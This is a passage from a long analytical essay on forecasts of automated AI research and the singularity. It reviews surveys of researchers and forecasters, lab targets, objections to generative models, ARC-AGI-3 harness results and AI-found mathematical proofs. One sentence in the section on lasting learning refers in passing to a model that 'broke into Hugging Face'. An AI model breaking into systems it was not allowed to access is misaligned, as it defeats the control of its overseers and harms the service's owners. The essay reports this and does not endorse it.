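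Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has revised his forecast in both directions. In August 2025, he wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that there had been fairly strong arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, with AI perhaps completing eight-hour tasks half the time by then. Instead, the length of tasks AI could complete half the time was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically, a speedup he did not consider dramatic.

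A commenter on *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), a copy of the AI Futures post, gave a median of early 2031 for full automation of AI research and a 25% chance by mid-2028. The commenter was probably Greenblatt, since a reply mentions the update he made after GPT-5. He soon added that the figures no longer matched his views, which had shifted toward slightly longer timelines after he thought more carefully.

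Later in 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported a large error in the other direction. Its author had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tests. It turned out to be about 20 times as long, and he thought the ratio could be well over 100. He concluded that AI was further along, and would progress faster that year, than he had believed.

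METR's result appears to have been another surprise. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. METR's plausible range for the overall acceleration starts at 1.3 times.

### Dates from the laboratories

OpenAI has a target of March 2028 for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The company says it is making strong progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* OpenAI gives no probability of meeting the target, so the date is not a median forecast. The standard is also lower than SAR, because a system that advances research alongside OpenAI's staff would meet it even if the company still needed them.

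Clark of Anthropic uses a stricter standard, full recursive self-improvement, which he compares to a 3D printer that could print a finer print head for itself without any outside technology. In the lecture he published in May 2026, he said this could happen within two years, "and possibly sooner", but in his list of specific predictions he placed it in December 2028. The news site The Decoder reported that month that he saw about a 30% chance of an AI building its successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028.

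These numbers are consistent. "Could happen within two years" describes a possibility, while Clark thought the event more likely than not by December 2028, with a 40% chance that it would come later or never. In October, before METR published its report, he moved his best guess to 2027, so he must have had other reasons for the change.

Anthropic has set a warning threshold for automated AI research rather than a target. It plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July.

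In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, published a paper on intelligence explosions with Clark, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and others. The paper shows that concern about the loop extends well beyond independent forecasters, but its authors' standing doesn't establish the value of λ − β.

### Whether the revisions went too far

Some people who take the loop seriously think the November forecasts overshot. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed down and nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He agrees that timelines should be shorter, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility.

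Mowshowitz also thinks much of the change was overdue. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate that AI was making the company's progress at least 1.5 times as fast. Anyone who believed that figure should have needed to revise their forecast only slightly in November. This criticism shows that METR's report contained less new information than the size of the revisions suggests, but not that the new dates are wrong.

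Others object that outsiders can't check the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as commercially sensitive, and that one skeptic found METR's report unconvincing because it was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that some of the evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year, but she agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. According to Mother Jones, most people in the AI safety community still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months.

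In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam disputes the measurements behind the short timelines by comparing them with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. Extending METR's curve implies that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that take people years. In the companies' own work, which is much messier than a test with a clear right answer, AI completes far shorter tasks. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's curve predicts.

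This doesn't directly contradict METR's finding about Anthropic. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published comparable details. METR also measured progress with scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on those tests while AI at all three companies still struggles with long, untidy projects. In that case, the date of SAR depends on how much of AI research consists of such projects.

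The forecast also depends on whether the gap between tests and real work is growing. The Redwood post estimated that AI's time horizon was shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tests by a factor of two or three, and that the gap wasn't growing quickly. Naam says it widens every month. At the 135-day doubling time Greenblatt reported in 2025, a constant factor of three would delay automated research by seven months, but a gap that kept widening could delay it by many years.

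## The later dates in surveys of researchers and forecasters

Most of the early dates given so far come from individuals or small groups, such as the AI Futures team, which expects AI to take over AI research in 2027. Surveys of hundreds or thousands of people usually give later dates, often in the 2040s for AI that can do everything people can. But the large surveys cover milestones that would come before the singularity rather than the singularity itself, and describing a milestone differently can change the answer by more than fifty years.

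### Polls of AI researchers

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. Most thought something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

The best-known of the earlier modern polls are by the philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports that the typical respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

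Critics objected to the sample. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. Most AI researchers at the time worked on narrow problems such as reading mammograms. People who think general intelligence is out of reach rarely go to conferences about building it, and the AGI groups gave the earliest dates.

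AI Impacts, a research organization, avoids this problem by inviting everyone who has recently published at leading AI conferences, whatever their specialty. It ran its first survey in 2016 and repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts also uses the term "high-level machine intelligence", but defines it much more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did. Under its definition, unaided machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

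In 2016 the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2061. The 2022 survey hardly changed the date, which *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) first reported as 2059 and later publications give as 2060. In October 2023, after ChatGPT's release, a survey of 2,778 researchers moved the date to 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but published only in September 2026, gives 2042. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio.

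AI Impacts calculates these dates from answers to two versions of a question, described in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Some people name the years by which they think the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. Others estimate the chance of reaching it within certain numbers of years, and they tend to give later forecasts. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves (1,714 in 2023).

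The year when the averaged curve reaches 50% can differ from the typical respondent's median. If just over half the researchers were certain of 2030 and the rest certain of 2100, the averaged curve would pass 50% in 2030. Real answers are less extreme, but when AI Impacts announced the 2023 results, it noted that individuals disagreed a lot.

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving the respondents covered in its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The low response rate could bias the result in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, while AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few people from the leading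 AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

The timing worries me less as a flaw in the method than as a limit on what anyone can infer from 2042.

 The respondents answered before GPT-5 and every model since, and their answers were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them.

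### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asks another group of respondents when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do each job better and more cheaply than people. In December 2024 the 50% date was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because occupations consist of tasks.

The gap was larger in earlier surveys, at about 104 years in 2022, when the date for occupations was 2164, and 69 years in 2023, when it was 2116. AI Impacts randomly assigns the two questions to different people, so no individual has to be inconsistent, but two random samples from the same group of researchers shouldn't be half a century apart on nearly the same event.

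AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, but thinks the definitions and wording contribute. One plausible explanation is that people asked about occupations first consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and name a job they expect to be among the last automated. It is easier to think of obstacles with a specific job in mind. People asked about "every task" may picture computer work and forget physical work such as plumbing.

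News reports nearly always use the earlier date. The 2022 announcement openly described its headline figure as "biasedly not including" the answers about occupations. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz called the 2023 edition a very large survey "full of contradictions".

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two sets of answers and estimates a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. It recommends quoting two such points instead of one median year. Averaging two incompatible answers doesn't make either one right, but a 55-year range describes the state of opinion better than the single year 2042.

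### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also asks the same questions of members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the latest AGI forecasts, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

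Its definition of AGI excludes physical work but is otherwise demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A footnote in the same article describes a different standard, top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, and anyone using that version might well give a later date.

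The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

Multiplying each figure by 80% removes that condition and gives AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises steadily between the last two dates, it reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The institute's subheading, "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", is easy to misread because 2050 is the median only under that condition.

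The experts' forecasts of AGI were also indirect, because the institute asked when more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. Asking people to predict what others will say can encourage honest answers and remove the need for someone to judge the outcome, but the resulting numbers can be mistaken for ordinary probabilities.

The institute made this mistake with an earlier question about a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030. It first presented the result as a 23% chance of the scenario. *Introducing LEAP* gives the corrected version, which is that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23% chance of a world so transformed that everyone would choose "rapid", and another is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to exaggerate it. Both would answer 23%.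 A critic who writes as titotal described the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

This is less of a problem for the AGI question, because a panelist estimates the chance of a definite event, which is a majority agreeing that AGI has arrived. But a majority may take years to form. Huang already says AGI has effectively arrived, and a panelist who expects long arguments about such claims should give a later date than the one they expect for the technology itself.

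The panel's answers also vary widely. In 2025, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even so, the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies.

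The experts' short-term forecasts may be too cautious. In the spring of 2026 they predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. While the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Metaculus and a newer poll

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register forecasts and see the combined result. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed combined forecasts of August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI, from about 1,900.

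The four-year difference comes from the definitions. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, do well on a reasoning test and school mathematics, and learn an old video game. To meet the definition with the later date, it must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, write programs and direct a robot that assembles a model car. Unlike the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, neither requires AI to surpass the best professionals in every office job.

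The most recent of these polls, by the news site Cybernews, surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. That definition is among the easiest to meet. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer was therefore three to five years. The sample is small and doesn't represent the whole field, so the poll can't show that researchers in general have shortened their forecasts this much since 2024.

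| Who answered | When | What they dated | Year with a 50% chance, or middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's four groups | 2012–2013 | Machines that do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | October 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | October 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |
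| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
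| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | First "weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | First general AI, including robotics | 2032 |
| Cybernews' researchers | October 2026 | AI that matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 |

### Questions about the singularity itself

AI Impacts comes closest to asking about a singularity with a question about a modern version of Good's argument. According to this argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 12% thought it quite likely, 17% likely, 21% about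 even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. Half gave it at least a roughly even chance.

Those answers don't include a date. Someone could be certain both that the argument is correct and that AI will never do nearly all research.

In 2016, the median respondent also gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty years. Most researchers evidently thought such machines would transform technology eventually, but few expected it to happen at once.

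Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a similar answer about superintelligence. Their median estimates were a 10% chance that it would follow human-level AI within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Respondents from the most-cited list gave only 5% and 50%. Metaculus also asks forecasters to estimate the gap between AGI and superintelligence, but in months. That unit may suggest a short gap, just as offering people "thirty years" may suggest a long one.

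The answers from 2012 to 2016 are the clearest on this subject but also the most out of date, because they predate the Transformer and everything built on it. AI Impacts kept the questions in its later surveys, and in 2023 it asked each participant one of three questions about the intelligence explosion (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*).

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports more recent views, though from far fewer people. It is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities. They largely agreed that AI would progress from an assistant to an autonomous developer of AI, but disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than company staff. This difference doesn't show which group is right, because company staff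 know more about unreleased systems but also work in places where belief in rapid progress is common. Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% thought AI could already improve itself recursively with little human help, and another 21.4% expected this within two years. Only 5.9% thought superintelligence existed, so at least a fifth of the respondents must believe self-improvement has begun without yet producing superintelligence. That fits Altman's "larval" stage better than a sudden explosion, though it could also mean they think the explosion has only just started.

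The Forecasting Research Institute uses the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, to ask how important AI will be by 2040. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts considered Level 8 the most likely outcome, at 35%, and gave Level 10 an average chance of 11%. Superforecasters put the chance of Level 10 at 8.5%. A singularity in Vinge's sense by 2040 would surely count as Level 10, but a forecast of Level 10 is not a forecast of a singularity under any of the usual definitions.

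### Why pooled counts mislead

Some websites try to settle the question by combining predictions. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, combines thousands of them in an analysis that mixes dates for AGI with dates for the singularity. Averaging the two kinds of dates can give a year in which nobody expects either event. For example, Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and the average of his dates is 2037.

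Pooling the predictions also gives the most weight to the largest survey. Together, Müller and Bostrom's polls and the four AI Impacts surveys had 5,618 participants. Almost half took part in the October 2023 survey, and 72% answered then or earlier. A median of all these predictions would mostly reflect what researchers thought three or more years ago. It might also count one person three times, because anyone who kept publishing could have answered in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

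80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* handles the same material better because it treats five groups of forecasters separately and discusses the weaknesses of each. It finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years, but judges none of the forecasts especially reliable and concludes that they "neither rule in nor rule out AGI arriving soon".

### How likely the next ten years are

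A median in the 2040s or 2050s can still include a substantial chance of early arrival. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the forecast for machines that can do every task was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A constant chance of just under 3% a year fits both figures closely. If the December 2024 answers, which put the chance at 50% within 18 years, follow the same pattern, the chance is nearly 4% a year, or about 32% over ten years. The 2023 forecast for machines that can do every occupation did not reach 10% until 2037.

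The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, which implies a somewhat lower chance by the end of 2036. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of general AI, as Metaculus defines it, above 50% by then. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a smaller survey from 2024 in which 63% of AI researchers expected AGI within 20 years, but that figure doesn't show how many expected it within ten.

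An explosion is less likely than the milestone before it. If machines that can do every task have a 32% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, and are about equally likely to arrive in any year until then, an average of five years would remain for a dramatic acceleration to follow. The 2016 answers were a 20% chance of this acceleration within two years of the milestone and 80% within thirty, which suggests a chance of between a quarter and a third within five. Multiplying that by 32% gives an 8% to 11% chance of an explosion by the end of 2036. This estimate is very rough because it combines answers from surveys eight years apart. It also leaves out an explosion that begins when AI can do AI research but not yet every other task, which the AI Futures authors consider the most likely route.

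Some of this probability also depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of the researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% thought it already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18% of the sample must have held both views, so some researchers who expected AGI soon also thought it would require a breakthrough.

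## The view that generative models lack what a singularity requires

Researchers who think AGI needs a breakthrough usually believe that generative models lack some ability that more data and computing won't supply. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of these, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

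That result is hard to apply to the models of late 2026, because developers now rely more on training by reward and on software that stores a model's notes. Someone who counts these as new approaches can agree with the 76% and still believe that AGI is close. The question was also about AGI, which an intelligence explosion may not require.

The critics disagree about what is missing. Marcus stresses reliability, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the models don't understand the physical world. Bostrom points to continual learning. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney add that the models have no goals of their own. Such an objection rules out a singularity only if the ability is in fact missing and an intelligence explosion requires it.

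### Reliability

Marcus has argued for years that language models make things up because their training rewards plausible text, whether or not it is true. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten specified tasks by the end of 2027. According to Live Science, the tasks include writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries. Two others are learning almost any new video game within hours and translating proofs from ordinary mathematical prose into a form a computer can check.

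In the summer of 2026, Marcus counted "no more than two" tasks that AI could do. He accepts that superintelligence may come someday but thinks it most likely won't come this decade.

The list is a better test of AGI than of an intelligence explosion. A machine could design excellent training methods without being able to write a good film, as many AI researchers can. The legal task is more relevant, because a system that makes up a court case might also make up an experimental result.

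METR's time horizons depend heavily on how reliable the model must be. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success, but only about 3.1 hours at 80%. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate against the logarithm of task length. If the two horizons are exactly 16 and 3.1 hours, the chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person t hours is 1/(1 + (t/16)^0.845), which implies much shorter horizons at higher success rates.

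| Required success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 1.2 hours |
| 95% | 29 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |

On this curve, a model that completes half of the tasks requiring two days' work still fails 1% of four-minute tasks. The last three rows are extrapolations, and a few faulty test questions could account for many of the failures on short tasks. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its suite has too few long tasks. Most of its tasks are self-contained software problems that a program can score, so the horizons don't show how well a model would handle a project with vague instructions and several colleagues. Skilled people also fail at many long tasks, so it is fairer to compare a model's success rate with theirs than with 100%.

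Models that operate ordinary software are improving but still make many mistakes. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-priced model, on 26 October 2026, and says it fills in forms and navigates programs more than three times as fast as its flagship. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that the error rate on an internal OpenAI benchmark fell from 53.6% for the previous Terra to 16.7%. Even at the lower rate, a model would complete ten tasks in a row only 16% of the time.

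Marcus's objection therefore still holds for work in which nobody notices the mistakes. When a person or a program can catch them, an unreliable system can try again, and its failures waste time and money but don't ruin the result.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC-AGI tests are designed to find abilities that people have and AI lacks. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few examples of a visual pattern and must work out the rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version. For the second version, the organizers kept only tasks that at least two untrained members of the public had solved.

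ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar game without instructions. The agent must infer both the rules and the goal (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities the games test: exploring, building a model to predict what will happen, setting goals from sparse rewards, and planning how to reach them.

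People can solve all the games. The best model scored about 0.5% in March and 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. Astra also scored 99.9% that same day.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

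OpenAI had reported the same effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level under the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored under the Standard harness at maximum effort.

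The Next Web also corrects a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which it and many others had published. Sol had used the Standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

The Standard scores are the right measure of how fast models have improved. The adapter score is more relevant to the claim that a generative system can't master something new, because memory is part of such a system and the adapter doesn't explain the games. Much of what looked like an inability to learn resulted from discarding the model's reasoning between moves.

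These results seriously weaken the objection that generative models fail whenever a problem differs from their training data. They are also relevant to Marcus and Brundage's video-game task, though commercial games are longer and messier. But developers had about five months to train models on similar games after the test came out, and keeping the scored games secret doesn't prevent this. The games also respond immediately to every move, so an agent can easily find out whether a guess was right.

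### Learning that lasts

A system that works out a game in an afternoon may retain nothing about it the next day. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, point out that a model's parameters are fixed by the time anyone uses it. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards and "learned nothing from what it did". Making it smarter would take another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of energy.

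Bostrom compares a generative model to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. This matters in practice because much of what a researcher knows about a project isn't written down, such as which colleague's code to distrust or why the team abandoned an obvious idea. Stored notes can preserve some of this, but a model has to reread them each time, and they contain only what somebody thought to record. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within a single game, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a system would get better at a job over six months.

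An intelligence explosion may not require individual models to keep learning after training, because Good's machines improve by designing successors. A laboratory could collect what its agents learned in March and use it to train the model it releases in June. Each model would stay fixed, but later models would build on what earlier ones learned, much as a scientific field advances although each new scientist has to learn it from scratch.

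Riemer and Peter accept that models already generate training data and write code for the software around them, but they emphasize that people start every loop of this self-improvement. That accurately describes partial self-improvement, but it doesn't show that people must always start the loop, since a program can launch a training run as easily as a person can. The objection does imply that the loop runs at the speed of training runs, which is much slower than a mind rewriting itself from minute to minute. If each run takes three months, then however capable the models are, a laboratory can complete only four generations a year.

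### The physical world

LeCun thinks large language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence because text leaves out most of what people know. A child learns that a hidden ball still exists, and that an unsupported cup falls, long before learning to read. In talks, LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about as much data as the largest language models get from text. He proposes systems that learn from video to predict how a scene will change, in an abstract form that leaves out unpredictable details such as the movement of individual leaves. They would plan by predicting the consequences of possible actions and choosing the action with the best predicted outcome.

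The byte count doesn't prove much, because most of what reaches the eye is repetition. His more serious claim is that a system can't plan well without a model of what its actions will do. ARC-AGI-3 requires agents to build such a model, and Astra's scores suggest that a generative model can do this for a simple game, though far more can go wrong in a kitchen.

Seth told Live Science that AI is very good at coding and mathematical proofs but still not so good at commonsense reasoning or acting in the real world. The most impressive recent result with robots comes from a factory, where Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. So AI can do some useful physical work outside a laboratory, but a robot that fails once in 25 attempts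 at a repetitive job is still far from matching a child's ability to cope with an unfamiliar room.

LeCun's objection holds if the definition of AGI includes physical work. It has less force against an intelligence explosion driven by better software, which requires no physical work. An explosion that depended on new chip factories would need either capable robots or many cooperative people.

### Goals and a common scale

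Riemer and Peter also object that these systems act only on goals people give them. Even for an agent, software outside the model has to store the goal and feed it back in at every step. Without that software and a prompt, the model does nothing.

This is true, but Good's mechanism works just as well if people supply the goal of building better AI. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out what to aim for in a game, and Astra often can. Riemer and Peter could reply that it does so only because someone asked it to play. No benchmark could refute this, because every benchmark gives the system a task. In their account, a person's goals come from having a body that must eat and sleep, and no test score could show that a model has such needs.

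They also deny that machines are catching up with people, since there is no single scale of intelligence on which to compare them. AI far exceeds us at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Marcus likewise calls intelligence multidimensional and doubts that our descendants will pick out one moment as the singularity. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask when AI will become "smarter than people". But an intelligence explosion would need AI to excel at improving AI, a much narrower requirement that it could meet while still failing at tasks children find easy.

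### New mathematics

An older objection is that generative models can only rearrange what people already know. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this, since a model can't have memorized their solutions.

Even problems with known answers have become too easy. FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult, mostly unpublished problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025, and Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut the hardest tier from 50 to 43 problems when it corrected them.

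Open problems provide stronger evidence. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero). These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the hypothesis, every zero except the negative even integers has a real part of 1/2.

Howlett reported in August, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, that Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. Anthropic described that progress as an unintended byproduct of asking Claude to prove the hypothesis.

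On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in which the zeros of the zeta function stay at least a fixed distance from real part 1. Number theorists have since worked through the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof introduces no new concepts, and quotes Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, calling it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

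Recombining old ideas can evidently accomplish more than mathematicians thought, since they had long expected that a proof would need new concepts. A skeptic could still call this rearranging, but human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from known ideas.

OpenAI also lowered the upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication, the operation that accounts for most of the computing in neural networks. The exponent describes how the number of arithmetic steps grows with the size of the matrices. The bound fell from about 2.37 to 9/4, so doubling the size multiplies the number of steps by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, reports that independent mathematicians have written up the argument and extended it. He sees such results as the start of a loop in which AI produces knowledge that helps to build better AI. This result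 may never speed up computing in practice, though, because a better exponent guarantees savings only for matrices above some size, which can be far larger than any in use.

A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof-checking language. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct.

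They had checked four things. The statement of the hypothesis was the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved that statement and not a subtly different one. Several independent programs checked every step of the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

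Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's checker applies fixed logical rules, so this isn't simply one AI checking another's work. Because programmers have written versions of the checker in several languages, a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also ran the check on his own computer and knew of at least three other checks by professional mathematicians.

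The other results of the autumn have had very different amounts of checking:

| Result | Announced by | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluids | OpenAI, September | Appears correct, but mathematicians have not fully vetted it |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | OpenAI, October | Experts have worked through the proof |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent of at most 9/4 | OpenAI, October | Independent mathematicians have written it up and extended it |
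| Six papers, one on factoring whole numbers | Google, autumn | No outside expert had checked them by late November |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude, November | Several programs have verified it, but nobody fully understands it |
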